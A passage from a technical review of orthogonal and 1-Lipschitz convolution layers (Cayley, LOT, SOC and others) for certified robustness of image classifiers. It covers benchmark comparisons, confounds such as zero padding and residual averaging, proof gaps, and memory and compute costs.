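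This comparison favors the Cayley layer, but when Trockman and Kolter tested different bounds, they were surprised at how similar the four best methods became once they scaled the Lipschitz constants. They suggested that controlling the Lipschitz constant, rather than orthogonality, may give the best balance between accuracy and robustness. They thought orthogonality might be an advantage only in deeper networks than the ones they had studied.

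Trockman and Kolter's residual networks did not settle the question, because they did not improve certified accuracy. Trockman and Kolter also measured these networks' accuracy under attack, this time with normalized images. A nine-layer residual network with Cayley layers had a clean accuracy of 81.70% and an accuracy under attack of 71.17%. With ordinary convolutions the figures were 89.22% and 68.20%, so the Cayley convolutions lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points and raised accuracy under attack by 3 points. RKO, which is not orthogonal, reached 71.01% under attack.

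*Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports a similar result for nearly orthogonal layers, comparing the Cayley layer with ordinary convolutions trained under a penalty for deviating from orthogonality. At two penalty strengths, the penalized network had better clean accuracy than the Cayley network and similar robustness to attacks. But a penalty doesn't fix the Lipschitz constant, so the network needs a separate bound before its robustness can be certified.

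The clearest evidence for orthogonality comes from estimating Wasserstein distances, a task in which a higher estimate is better. Trockman and Kolter repeated an experiment by Li and colleagues, and the Cayley layer reached 10.72, against 10.08 for BCOP, 9.18 for RKO and 7.50 for spectral normalization. They ran the Cayley network only once per learning rate, but the layers rank in the order one would expect if exact orthogonality helped. The differences were much smaller in classification, where a network also has to generalize to new images, than in this task, which rewards steepness directly.

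### A wider network and a rerun

Widening KWLarge raised certified accuracy more than changing its layers had. Trockman and Kolter report 61.13% for a Cayley network with kernels of size 5 and three times as many channels. Using six or eight times the original width brought no further gain. For BCOP at triple width, they give 60.55% in one place and 59.69% in another, so the Cayley layer's lead at this size was either 0.6 or 1.4 points.

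In *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) retrained the triple-width Cayley network and averaged three runs. They also trained SOC networks with 10 and 20 layers. Trockman and Kolter had reported certified accuracy only at a radius of 36/255, and the rerun added results at the two larger radii.

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
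|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley, triple width | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC, 10 layers | 77.6 | 62.0 | 45.0 | 29.5 |
| SOC, 20 layers | 78.0 | 62.7 | 46.0 | 30.3 |

The Cayley network's certified accuracy held up, though its clean accuracy was about two points lower than in the original. SOC has higher certified accuracy at the smallest radius and lower at the other two, so these figures don't establish which layer is better. The loss may explain much of the reversal. Meunier and colleagues trained the SOC networks with cross-entropy, which decreases little as the margin widens once the correct class has a high probability, whereas a hinge loss penalizes any margin below its target.

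The rerun also suggests how much results can vary between laboratories. Singla and colleagues had reported 61.87% at 36/255 for the same 20-layer SOC network, 0.8 points below the rerun. That difference is about as large as the Cayley layer's lead over BCOP in KWLarge.

The layer that Meunier and colleagues proposed themselves bears on the doubt about orthogonality. It computes

z = x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀσ(Wx + b),

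where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W, and σ is an activation such as ReLU that never decreases and never stretches a distance. The term Wᵀσ(Wx + b) is the gradient of a convex function. A step against such a gradient never moves two points farther apart if the step is short enough, and the factor 2/‖W‖² is the longest step for which this is guaranteed. The layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz, but it can shrink signals and gradients. A network with 20 such convolutions reached 62.3% at 36/255, and one with 120 reached 64.4%. These networks had a different shape from KWLarge, so the figures do not rank the layers, but they show that a network can match the certified accuracy of 2021's orthogonal networks without orthogonal layers.

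### LOT against SOC at eight depths

Xu and colleagues tested LOT on LipConvnet, the family of networks that *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* introduced to test SOC. LipConvnet-N has N convolutions in five stages. Each stage ends with a convolution of stride 2, which halves the height and width of the image and doubles the number of channels, up to 1,024. All other convolutions have stride 1, so LipConvnet-5 contains only the five stride-2 layers.

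These networks are much deeper than KWLarge, and the earlier types of orthogonal layer lost accuracy at 40 layers. BCOP's certified accuracy at 36/255 fell from 58.01% with 5 layers to 38.87% with 40. SOC's rose from 59.16% with 5 layers to 61.92% with 20, then fell to 54.36% with 40.

Singla and colleagues then added two improvements that work with any orthogonal layer. Certificate regularization rewards large certificates directly. It changes the loss to

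cross-entropy − γ · max(0, M)/√2,

where M is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and γ sets the strength of the reward. For a misclassified image M is negative and the second term vanishes. Without this cutoff, the term penalized misclassified images so heavily that the certificates of the others stayed small.

The other improvement, the Householder activation, generalizes MaxMin. It takes a pair of numbers z and a trained vector v of length 1. If v·z is positive, it leaves the pair as it is, and otherwise it reflects the pair across the line perpendicular to v:

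z → z − 2(v·z)v.

A reflection preserves length, and both rules give the same result on the line, so the function is continuous. With v = (1, −1)/√2, the reflection swaps the two numbers and the activation is MaxMin. Training can set a different line for each pair of channels.

Xu and colleagues trained LOT with and without these two additions for 200 epochs, using gradient descent with momentum. Their figures for SOC match those Singla and colleagues had published, to the hundredth of a point. The table shows certified accuracy at 36/255 in percent.

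| Layers | SOC, plain | LOT, plain | Lead | SOC, with both additions | LOT, with both additions | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.18 | 61.76 | 2.58 | 60.37 | 62.07 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 60.86 | 62.54 | 1.68 | 62.57 | 63.12 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 61.36 | 63.40 | 2.04 | 62.96 | 63.84 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 61.87 | 63.54 | 1.67 | 62.63 | 64.30 | 1.67 |
| 25 | 60.17 | 62.77 | 2.60 | 61.98 | 64.49 | 2.51 |
| 30 | 59.06 | 62.76 | 3.70 | 60.64 | 64.36 | 3.72 |
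| 35 | 58.50 | 62.62 | 4.12 | 61.30 | 63.55 | 2.25 |
| 40 | 54.39 | 62.69 | 8.30 | 59.04 | 63.50 | 4.46 |

LOT is ahead of SOC at every depth. Its lead shrinks at first, then grows mostly because SOC gets worse. With both additions, SOC loses 3.9 points between 15 and 40 layers, while LOT loses one point between 25 and 40. The lead on CIFAR-100 also shrinks and then grows, from 1.8 points at 5 layers to 0.3 at 10 and 2.0 at 40.

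The LOT figures have no measure of spread. The lead is in the same direction at all eight depths in both settings, which is hard to attribute to chance, though the half-point lead at 10 layers could be chance on its own.

### Why the gap widens with depth

Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to LOT's greater expressiveness and its lack of a bias toward the identity. This explanation does not fit the pattern well. A SOC layer can turn a part of the signal by at most about 120 degrees, but two layers in a row can turn it further, so the restriction should matter less and the gap should shrink as layers are added.

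The bias toward the identity is also weaker than Xu and colleagues suggest. According to *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, SOC divides its kernel by a norm and multiplies it by 0.7 before taking the exponential, so small initial weights and weight decay don't make the rescaled kernel small. The largest singular value of the skew-symmetric convolution is at least 0.7 when the image is at least 3 by 3 pixels. Every such SOC layer rotates some part of the signal by at least 40 degrees, so training cannot reduce an unneeded layer to the identity.

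LOT networks can do this because their layers with equal numbers of input and output channels start as the identity and average their output with their input. The activation after such a layer usually has no effect at first either, because MaxMin does not change a pair that the previous activation has already sorted. A 40-layer LOT network therefore starts out almost as a 5-layer network, and the other layers can gradually take effect during training. The SOC networks in the comparison did not use this averaging.

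A test at 20 layers supports this explanation. Xu and colleagues trained both kinds of network with and without averaging, leaving out certificate regularization and Householder activations.

| Layer | Averaging | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | no | 76.90 | 61.87 | 45.79 | 31.08 |
| SOC | yes | 76.97 | 61.76 | 45.46 | 30.29 |
| LOT | no | 77.16 | 62.14 | 45.78 | 30.95 |
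| LOT | yes | 77.86 | 63.54 | 47.15 | 32.12 |

Without averaging, LOT leads SOC by 0.27 points at the smallest radius and is very slightly behind at the other two. Averaging adds 1.4 points to LOT and nothing to SOC, so it accounts for most of LOT's lead at this depth.

Averaging doesn't help SOC at 20 layers, where SOC trains well. It might help at 40 layers, where SOC has lost 7.5 points, but that test is missing. Ordinary residual networks trained without certificates give some reason to expect it would, because SOC's advantage over BCOP was smaller in them than in LipConvnet. *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* suggests that this is because gradients can travel through the residual connections and depend less on the convolutions. If averaging helped deep SOC networks in the same way, much of LOT's lead at 40 layers would disappear.

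The activation also affects certified accuracy. At 40 layers, replacing MaxMin with the Householder activation raised SOC's certified accuracy from 54.39% to 58.12%, but at 20 layers it made almost no difference. The convolution is therefore not the only cause of the weakness of deep SOC networks.

LipConvnet-5 gives the paper's most direct comparison of LOT and SOC, because averaging cannot explain LOT's lead of 1.7 to 2.6 points there. A network can average a layer's output with its input only if both have the same shape, and LipConvnet-5 has only stride-2 layers, which change the shape. LOT may lead because it computes a semi-orthogonal convolution of the required shape, whereas SOC computes a convolution with as many output channels as input channels and then discards the surplus. None of these papers tests this explanation.

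Xu and colleagues also built an 18-layer residual network from LOT layers, with averages in place of sums, but it reached only 68.85% clean accuracy and 45.46% certified accuracy at 36/255. Trockman and Kolter also failed to improve certified accuracy with residual networks. Averaging seems to help make a network like LipConvnet trainable, but copying a standard residual architecture does not work as well.

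### Half a million unlabeled images

In their abstract, Xu and colleagues highlight a certified accuracy of 42.39% at radius 108/255, compared with a previous best of 36.04%. To reach it, they trained a network on the labeled images of CIFAR-10, used it to label 500,000 additional images, and trained a second network on both sets. The previous best came from a SOC network trained only on the labeled CIFAR-10 images.

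Xu and colleagues also trained SOC with the additional data. These are the results for 20 layers, with certificate regularization and Householder activations.

| Layer | Training data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | labeled only | 76.34 | 62.63 | 48.69 | 36.04 |
| SOC | with unlabeled images | 70.95 | 61.72 | 51.78 | 42.01 |
| LOT | labeled only | 77.12 | 64.30 | 49.49 | 36.34 |
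| LOT | with unlabeled images | 71.86 | 62.86 | 52.24 | 42.39 |

Training SOC on the additional images accounts for 5.97 of the 6.35 points between 36.04% and 42.39%, and changing the layer from SOC to LOT adds the other 0.38. The additional images lower both networks' clean accuracy by more than five points. They also lower certified accuracy at 36/255, by 1.4 points for LOT and 0.9 for SOC. Whether they are worth using therefore depends on the radius of interest.

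The drop in certified accuracy at the small radius also depends on the loss function and activation. Without certificate regularization and Householder activations, the unlabeled images raised LOT's certified accuracy at 108/255 from 32.12% to 38.52%. At 36/255, LOT was almost unchanged at 63.37%, and SOC gained 0.6 points.

Xu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about two-class problems, which bounds the second network's error by

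4/(c − 1) · E + (2c + 2)/(c − 1) · μ.

E is the error of the network that assigned the labels, and μ is the share of images whose neighborhoods overlap with another class. c measures how much a set of images within a class grows when all their neighbors are added. By definition, c is at most 1/a, where a is the labeling network's highest error rate in any class. Xu and colleagues assume that c is greater than 3 and conclude that the second network will usually make fewer errors than the first.

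But the factor 4/(c − 1) is below 1 only if c is greater than 5, which requires an error rate below 20% in every class. If the classes are equally large, a labeling network with 77% clean accuracy, about the level of the LOT networks, has an error rate of at least 23% in one or more classes. Then c is at most about 4.3 and the factor is at least 1.2. The theorem therefore does not rule out that the second network is worse than the first, and in the experiments its clean accuracy was indeed lower. The bound does not explain the gain at large radii, which was found experimentally.

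### Why 59.16% and 63.50% do not compare the two layers

The 4.3-point gap between the 40-layer LOT network (63.50%) and the Cayley network (59.16%) can't be credited to LOT alone, because the two networks differ in nearly everything, not just the orthogonal layer.

| | Cayley, 59.16% | LOT, 63.50% |
|---|---|---|
| Network | KWLarge | LipConvnet-40 |
| Loss | hinge loss | cross-entropy with certificate regularization |
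| Activation | MaxMin | Householder |
| Padding at the edges | circular | zeros |
| Averaging with the input | no | yes |
| Optimizer | Adam | gradient descent with momentum |
| Reported figure | mean of five runs | one figure without spread |

Several of these differences have an effect of a point or more by themselves. Tripling the width of KWLarge added about two points for the Cayley layer. Averaging added 1.4 points for LOT at 20 layers, and zero padding added 2.4 points in another test at that depth. Certificate regularization and Householder activations together added 0.8 points at 40 layers. These effects come from different networks, so they cannot simply be summed, but together they are large enough to account for the whole difference.

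A fairer comparison puts both layers into the same network. Singla and colleagues trained LipConvnet networks with Cayley, BCOP and SOC layers, and made SOC their main baseline because it performed best. Xu and colleagues found that LOT outperformed SOC in the same family of networks. This suggests that LOT would also outperform the Cayley layer there, but they published no results for Cayley layers, and most of LOT's lead over SOC at 20 layers came from averaging, which could also be used in a Cayley network.

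## Circular convolution and the edges of the image

The two networks differ in padding, which affects the guarantee. The Cayley layer and LOT are exactly orthogonal only as circular convolutions, which treat opposite edges of the image as adjacent. LOT pads the image with zeros to separate these edges, so it is no longer exactly orthogonal.

### Why the guarantee needs wrap-around

The split into frequency blocks works only if shifting a wave multiplies it by a constant. With zero padding, the shifted wave is not a multiple of the original, because it loses values at one edge and gains zeros at the other. In the running example with wrap-around, the kernel (1, 1/2, 0, 0) turns the uniform row (1, 1, 1, 1) into (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5). With zero padding, the first pixel has no predecessor, so the result is (1, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), which is a mixture of all four waves. Because the frequencies now affect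 one another, making every block unitary no longer makes the layer orthogonal.

Avoiding the Fourier transform does not help, because zero-padded convolutions are almost never orthogonal. Li and colleagues give a short proof for a row of pixels. Let the kernel consist of the matrices A₋ₖ to Aₖ, one per window position, with A₀ acting on the pixel itself. If the layer is orthogonal, the rows of its full matrix are orthonormal. For an output pixel in the middle of the row, this means that

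Σ AᵢAᵢᵀ = I, with i running from −k to k.

At the first pixel, half the window extends past the edge, so the same equation must hold with i running only from 0 to k. At the last pixel, it must hold with i running from −k to 0. Adding the two edge equations and subtracting the one for the middle gives A₀A₀ᵀ = I. The remaining terms AᵢAᵢᵀ must then add up to zero, which is possible only if every Aᵢ with i ≠ 0 is zero. Such a kernel mixes the channels at each pixel without using neighboring pixels. *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* establishes the same restriction for images.

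A layer can also skip padding and place the window only where it fits inside the image. That paper shows that such a layer cannot preserve the length of every input either. A signal in the top left corner is multiplied only by the window's top left weights, and a signal in the bottom right corner only by its bottom right weights. To preserve the length of both signals, the squares of the weights in each set must add up to 1. But a signal in the middle is multiplied by all the weights, whose squares would add up to at least 2. The software library *Orthogonium* includes tests to check that it rejects combinations of settings for which no orthogonal convolution exists.

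### What wrap-around does to an image

In a landscape photograph, a circular convolution treats the top row of sky as adjacent to the bottom row of grass. On a 32 by 32 grid, a 3 by 3 window crosses an edge at 124 of the 1,024 positions, or 12%. The share grows as the network shrinks the image, to 44% on an 8 by 8 grid and 75% on a 4 by 4 grid. The Cayley layer and LOT also spread the trained kernel over the whole grid, so every output depends at least slightly on pixels across an edge.

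Trockman and Kolter expected that the wraparound would not have a large impact if the subjects of the images tend to be centered. The edges then show mostly background, and mixing background with background should do little harm. This argument is strongest for the early layers, because deeper in the network each position summarizes a larger region of the photograph, so even a position at the edge can include part of the subject.

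### A border of zeros

For a kernel of k by k weights and an image of w by w pixels, LOT proceeds as follows.

1. Add k rows or columns of zeros on each side, which gives a grid of w + 2k by w + 2k.
2. Apply the circular layer to this larger grid.
3. Cut the border off again.

With a 3-by-3 kernel, a 32-by-32 image becomes a 38-by-38 grid. Six columns of zeros now separate the right edge of the image from the left edge where the grid wraps around.

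The result is still 1-Lipschitz. Write P for the step that adds the zeros, Q for the orthogonal layer on the larger grid and C for the cut. Adding zeros leaves the length of a signal unchanged, and so does Q. Cutting removes some entries and can only shorten it. All three steps are linear, so for any two inputs x and x′

‖CQPx − CQPx′‖ ≤ ‖QP(x − x′)‖ = ‖P(x − x′)‖ = ‖x − x′‖.

If Q can shrink signals but not enlarge them, because it reduces the number of channels or because Newton's iteration stopped early, the first equality becomes another ≤ and the conclusion still holds. The proof doesn't depend on how the layer computes Q, so a Cayley layer could use the same border.

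The padded layer does not preserve length, however. If b stands for the values in the border after step 2 and y for the final output, then

‖x‖² = ‖y‖² + ‖b‖²,

and the cut discards b. In the extreme case it discards everything. Suppose that Q shifts a row by one pixel to the right. The row (0, 0, 0, 1), with one zero added on each side, becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) and after the shift (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The only nonzero value is now in the border, and the output is zero. One singular value of the padded layer is therefore 0, although all those of Q are 1. The gradient of this pixel is zero as well.

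Usually the loss is much smaller. With LOT's version of the kernel (1, 1/2) on a long row, a signal at the last pixel loses about 7% of its squared length, and one at the first pixel loses about 6%. A uniform row of 32 pixels loses about 0.3%. A layer that acts as the identity leaves the border at zero and loses nothing, so the LOT layers that start from the identity are still orthogonal when training begins.

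The zeros also do not completely separate opposite edges. Six columns of zeros would be enough if the kernel stayed 3-by-3, but orthogonalization spreads it over the whole padded grid. In the example, the last pixel of an unpadded row affects the first with a weight of 0.259, and the first affects the last with a weight of magnitude 0.225. Adding two zeros on each side, as LOT does for a kernel of width 2, reduces these to about 0.001 and 0.007. The connection is stronger for kernels whose weights decline more slowly.

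### How much the zeros matter

Xu and colleagues tested the border on LipConvnet-20, without certificate regularization or Householder activations. The table shows certified accuracy in percent, with SOC's results on the same network for comparison.

| Layer | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOT, circular | 61.15 | 43.83 | 28.78 |
| LOT, with zeros | 63.54 | 47.15 | 32.12 |
| SOC | 61.87 | 45.79 | 31.08 |

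Padding with zeros raises LOT's certified accuracy by 2.4 points at the smallest radius and by 3.3 at the other two. These gains are single figures without a measure of spread, but even the smaller one is more than six times the standard deviation among Trockman and Kolter's Cayley runs. Wrap-around therefore did more harm than Trockman and Kolter had expected, at least in this network.

Circular LOT is behind SOC at all three radii, by 0.7, 2.0 and 2.3 points. LOT's lead of 1.7 points at 36/255 therefore depends on zero padding. It also depends on averaging each layer's output with its input, since LOT was barely ahead of SOC without it. The circular network presumably used averaging, because the padded network in this test has exactly the same accuracy as the one with averaging. If so, neither addition is enough by itself to give LOT a clear lead at this depth. Neither is specific to the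 inverse square root, so the experiment gives little reason to think that formula explains the advantage over SOC. Xu and colleagues report the padding test only for 20 layers, so it does not show what causes LOT's lead in the shallowest and deepest networks.

SOC can use zero padding and still be orthogonal. It works directly on pixels, and a zero-padded convolution minus its transpose is still skew-symmetric, so the exponential is orthogonal. This does not contradict the proof by Li and colleagues, because the exponential's weights vary with position near the edges, so it is no longer a convolution. The frequency blocks in LOT and the Cayley layer require the same weights at every position.

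LipConvnet's design may explain why the zeros help so much. The image has shrunk to 2 by 2 positions by the last stage, and on such a small grid a circular 3-by-3 window covers some positions more than once. LOT's rule surrounds these four positions with zeros to make an 8 by 8 grid, which makes a much larger difference than adding the same border to a 32 by 32 image.

### A new image size

The border changes the size of the grid and therefore the frequencies at which the layer has to compute its matrices. The formula for a frequency block works at any pair of angles, and an n by n grid uses the multiples of 360/n degrees. The angles are 11.25 degrees apart on a 32 by 32 grid and 7.5 degrees apart on a 48 by 48 grid. The two grids share only the multiples of 22.5 degrees, which account for 256 of the larger grid's 2,304 frequencies. The layer has to compute new matrices for the rest, so a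 LOT network that stores its finished matrices for evaluation can use them for only one image size.

The layer stays orthogonal without retraining when the image size changes, because the Cayley transform produces a unitary matrix at every angle, and so does the polar factor wherever the block is invertible. The function the layer computes changes slightly, because the kernel on a small circle is the kernel for a long row wrapped around that circle, with the weights that land on the same pixel added together. For the kernel (1, 1/2), LOT's weights at the first two pixels are 0.947 and 0.224 on a circle of four pixels, but 0.934 and 0.259 on a long row.

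A small kernel that is orthogonal by itself, like those of BCOP, does not depend on the image size in this way. *Existence, Stability and Scalability* uses a test that involves only the kernel, so a kernel that passes is orthogonal on every grid. With one channel, the dot product of the kernel with a shifted copy of itself, without wrapping around, must be 1 for no shift and 0 for every other shift. With several channels, the same test uses matrices. The paper also proves that a kernel that nearly passes gives a nearly orthogonal layer, even on large images.

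The Cayley kernel (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, 1/2) fails the test. Its dot products with copies of itself shifted by one, two and three pixels are −1/4, 0 and 1/4. On a circle of four pixels, a shift by three is also a shift by one in the other direction, so −1/4 and 1/4 add up to zero, and the kernel is orthogonal only because its two ends overlap in this way.

### One channel: a shift, if the image is large enough

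Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use a theorem to justify a network without convolutions. The theorem states that a circular convolution with one input and one output channel preserves length if and only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a layer shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. Hu and colleagues therefore replace convolutions within a channel with shifts, and combine channels with orthogonal matrices.

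The theorem as stated is too general because it doesn't limit the size of the kernel relative to the image. On a 4 by 4 image, a kernel with the weights 1/2, −1/2, 1/2 and 1/2 in one row and zeros elsewhere has four nonzero weights and preserves length, because it applies the orthogonal Cayley kernel to every row of the image.

The gap is in the second half of the proof. Hu and colleagues first show correctly that every response must have magnitude 1. From this they keep only two conditions, that the squares of the weights add up to 1 and that the sum of the weights is 1 or −1. The Cayley kernel satisfies both. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

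(Σ kᵢ)² ≤ N Σ kᵢ²

for the N nonzero weights kᵢ, which under the two conditions means only that 1 ≤ N. The proof continues as if the two sides had to be equal, which would force N = 1, but nothing requires this.

The conclusion is nevertheless correct if the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high, where k is the width of the kernel. For a row, suppose that the first and last of the k weights are not zero. When a copy of the kernel is shifted by k − 1 pixels, its first weight overlaps the last weight of the original. On a circle of 2k − 1 or more pixels, no other weights overlap, so the dot product of the kernel and its copy is the product of these two weights, which is not zero. The layer therefore isn't orthogonal unless k = 1. In two dimensions, the same argument applies to the first and last nonzero weights in reading order. For a 3-by-3 kernel, a 5-by-5 image is large enough.

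With this condition, the theorem shows what the Fourier layers gain from their large kernels. The Cayley layer and LOT can combine neighboring pixels within a single channel, which a layer with a small orthogonal kernel cannot do. This requires a kernel that reaches around the image, so both layers also have to deal with wrap-around.

### Zeros or wrap-around in later networks

In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose the BRO layer, which also makes each frequency block unitary, and use a narrower version of LOT's border. For a k-by-k kernel, they add k/2 zeros, rounded down, on each side. A 3-by-3 kernel therefore gets one zero per side, which leaves two between opposite edges. This is just enough to stop the trained kernel from reaching across, but the orthogonalized kernel still does. Lai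 and colleagues report that the padding improves performance, and note that removing the border afterward slightly reduces the signal's norm but doesn't invalidate the certificate.

For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, they don't cut the border off. They found that keeping it helps, and attribute this to the information it preserves. Layers with equal numbers of input and output channels also preserve length exactly again, because the term for the discarded border drops out of the equation above. However, every layer with a 3-by-3 kernel now makes the image two pixels wider and higher, so the network compensates with a larger stride when it later shrinks the image.

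Hu and colleagues went back to wrap-around. Their network shifts some channels by one pixel in each of the four directions and leaves the others in place. A circular shift moves a value that leaves at one edge to the opposite edge, next to unrelated values, while zero padding discards the value and puts a zero there instead. Like Xu and colleagues, they first found that zeros worked better, but they suspected a different cause. The network may be able to use zeros at the edges to work out where in the image a value is, which it can't do with a circular convolution or shift because these treat all positions alike.

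To test this, they added a positional embedding, a trained number for each pixel position that the network adds to all channels at that position. Adding the same numbers to every image leaves the distances between images unchanged, so it doesn't affect the Lipschitz constant. The table shows certified accuracy, in percent, at 36/255.

| Shifts | Positional embedding | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
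| Circular | no | 72.1 | 43.2 |
| Zeros | no | 72.4 | 43.5 |
| Circular | yes | 73.2 | 44.1 |
| Zeros | yes | 72.6 | 43.7 |

Zero padding is 0.3 points ahead of circular shifts on both data sets without the embedding, but 0.6 and 0.4 points behind with it. The embedding adds about a point to the circular network and only 0.2 to the zero-padded one, as one would expect if the zeros already supplied most of the information about position. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage of circular shifts to their exact preservation of length. The differences are small and are reported without a measure of spread, but they have the same direction on both data sets.

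Position may account for part of LOT's gain from zero padding too, but probably not for most of it. The gain was 2.4 points in LipConvnet-20, eight times the 0.3 points in LipNeXt. LipConvnet also gets information about position from its stride-2 layers, which put the four pixels of each square into separate channels. LipNeXt ends by pooling each channel over all positions, which discards the location of whatever the earlier layers detected. Training a circular LOT network with a positional embedding would show how much of the 2.4 points comes from position and how much from keeping opposite edges apart, but Xu and colleagues did not do this.

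## The cost of one matrix computation per frequency

Zero padding also adds computation to a Fourier layer, because a larger grid has more frequencies and the layer computes a matrix for each one. These matrix computations are the main computational load of the Cayley layer and LOT during training. The work grows with the area of the image and with the cube of the number of channels, whereas the work BCOP needs to build its kernel doesn't depend on the size of the image.

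### Work per weight update and work per image

Before a Cayley layer with c input and c output channels on an n by n grid can process an image, it has to turn its kernel into one unitary matrix per frequency. It first pads and transforms c² small kernels, one for each pair of input and output channels, which takes on the order of c²n² log n operations. It then inverts a c by c matrix at only about n²/2 frequencies, because opposite frequencies have conjugate blocks. Each inversion takes about c³ multiplications, so all of them take about c³n²/2. The inversions take more operations than the transforms once c is clearly larger than log n, as it is in nearly every layer.

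Applying the finished matrices to an image takes less computation than constructing them. The layer transforms c input channels, multiplies a matrix by a vector at each frequency, and transforms c output channels back. The matrix-vector products take about c²n²/2 multiplications.

The kernel changes only when training updates the weights, so all the images in a batch share one set of inversions. Inverting the blocks takes about as many multiplications as applying them to c images, where c is the number of channels. For a batch of 256 images, the inversions therefore add about 25% to the work of applying the blocks if the layer has 64 channels, and about 200% if it has 512.

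The table compares a layer of each width. It counts multiplications of complex numbers, each of which takes up 8 bytes.

| | n = 32, c = 64 | n = 8, c = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks to invert | 544 | 40 |
| Multiplications for all inversions | 143 million | 5.4 billion |
| Multiplications per image | 2.2 million | 10.5 million |
| Size of the transformed weights | 18 MB | 84 MB |
| Size of the 3-by-3 kernel | 0.15 MB | 9.4 MB |

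The layer on the small grid has less than a tenth as many blocks, but inverting them all takes 38 times as many multiplications. Many image classifiers halve the image's height and width and double the number of channels from one stage to the next. The number of blocks then falls to about a quarter while each inversion takes eight times as much computation, so the total computation per layer roughly doubles with every stage.

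The blocks do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can invert many of them at once. Trockman and Kolter note that full parallelization would reduce the running time to the order of n² log n + c³. Their published code inverts I + A and then multiplies the inverse by I − A, but this multiplication is unnecessary because Q = 2(I + A)⁻¹ − I.

LOT's border of zeros increases the work by the largest factor when the image is smallest. With a 3-by-3 kernel, it multiplies the number of frequencies by 1.41 on a 32 by 32 grid and by 16 on a 2 by 2 grid. In LipConvnet, the smallest grids also have the most channels, so each matrix there takes the most computation.

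### Memory during training

The transformed weights of a layer with 512 channels on a 32 by 32 grid take 1.1 GB of memory, in 544 blocks of 262,144 entries each. The 3-by-3 kernel from which the layer computes them takes 9.4 MB. For any number of channels, the transformed weights take 121 times as much memory as the kernel on this grid, but only about 9 times as much on an 8 by 8 grid.

Training needs several arrays of this size, because backpropagation uses intermediate results from the forward pass. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) works out the time and memory requirements of seven kinds of layer. Its technical appendix counts three arrays for the Cayley layer: the transformed weights, the inverses, and the products of the inverses with I − A. These take about 3.4 GB for the layer with 512 channels. A program written specifically for this layer could use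 less memory, since the derivative of the Cayley transform requires only the finished matrix Q.

LOT needs far more memory than the Cayley layer because it approximates the inverse square root with ten Newton steps, and the gradient must pass back through all of them. Prach and colleagues count four matrices per step at each frequency, or 40 after ten steps. LOT's code also uses a Fourier transform for complex data, which ignores the conjugate symmetry, so it computes all n² blocks instead of half of them. By this count, LOT keeps about 27 times as many numbers in memory as the Cayley layer and performs about 40 times as many multiplications. Using the symmetry would halve both figures. A smaller batch would not reduce the memory for these matrices, because they depend only on the weights. Recomputing the Newton steps during backpropagation would reduce it but take more time.

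The largest network that Prach and colleagues tested has five stages of five convolutions each and starts with 128 channels on a 32 by 32 grid. Each stage halves n and doubles c, so n²c² stays the same, and every convolution stores about 5.4 GB of matrices if it uses LOT. The 25 convolutions would need about 134 GB. The graphics processor had 80 GB, and the LOT version of this network did not fit.

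Prach and colleagues then cut the iteration to two steps. The network now fit, but its accuracy was so far below that of the other methods that they left it out of their tables. This is probably because two Newton steps multiply a singular value by at most 2.25, and LOT's rescaling makes the singular values small before the first step. Even an identity kernel with 128 channels starts with singular values of 0.30, which two steps raise only to 0.61. A layer that should pass on its input unchanged would therefore shrink it by 39%, and 25 such layers would leave hardly any signal. Wider layers would shrink their input more.

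### After training

A Cayley network can store its computed matrices after training, as LOT does, because the weights no longer change. Each pass then requires only the Fourier transforms and matrix-vector products. Trockman and Kolter's published code for the Cayley layer repeats the inversions at every pass, even during evaluation, so Prach and colleagues added the storage step.

The products take fewer multiplications than an ordinary convolution. A 3-by-3 convolution with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid takes 37.7 million real multiplications. The Fourier layer takes 2.2 million complex multiplications, equivalent to 8.9 million real ones, plus comparatively few operations for the transforms.

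In practice, the Fourier layer is slower than an ordinary convolution. Prach and colleagues found that a Cayley network with stored matrices was as fast as one built from the layers of Meunier and colleagues, each of which applies two ordinary convolutions. They think this is because common software has a special algorithm for small kernels that can be up to 2.5 times faster. LOT networks processed about half as many images per second as Cayley networks, which Prach and colleagues attribute to LOT's use of a Fourier transform for complex data, an implementation choice that the inverse square root does not require.

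Converting the finished matrices back into a kernel would not help because, as Brau and colleagues point out, the kernel would be as large as the image and take far too much computation to apply. On a 32 by 32 grid it would have 1,024 positions instead of the 9 in a 3 by 3 kernel, so an ordinary convolution would take 114 times as many multiplications. Each layer therefore has to transform its input and output for every image, and the network has to keep the matrices in memory. For the layer with 512 channels on a 32 by 32 grid, they take up 1.1 GB with the Cayley program and twice as much with LOT's, even without the border of zeros.

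*LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids both the Fourier transforms and the large matrices. It uses the Cayley transform to construct small kernels that a trained network can apply as ordinary convolutions. Pauli and colleagues report that their networks ran orders of magnitude faster after training than Lipschitz-bounded networks that parameterize their convolutions in the Fourier domain. According to them, Fourier layers either perform additional nonlinear operations or use kernels as large as the image. Kernels that large could cause such a gap, but a network that stores its matrices and multiplies in the Fourier domain doesn't need them, and the measurements by Prach and colleagues suggest that its speed disadvantage is much smaller.

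### Running times in the two original papers

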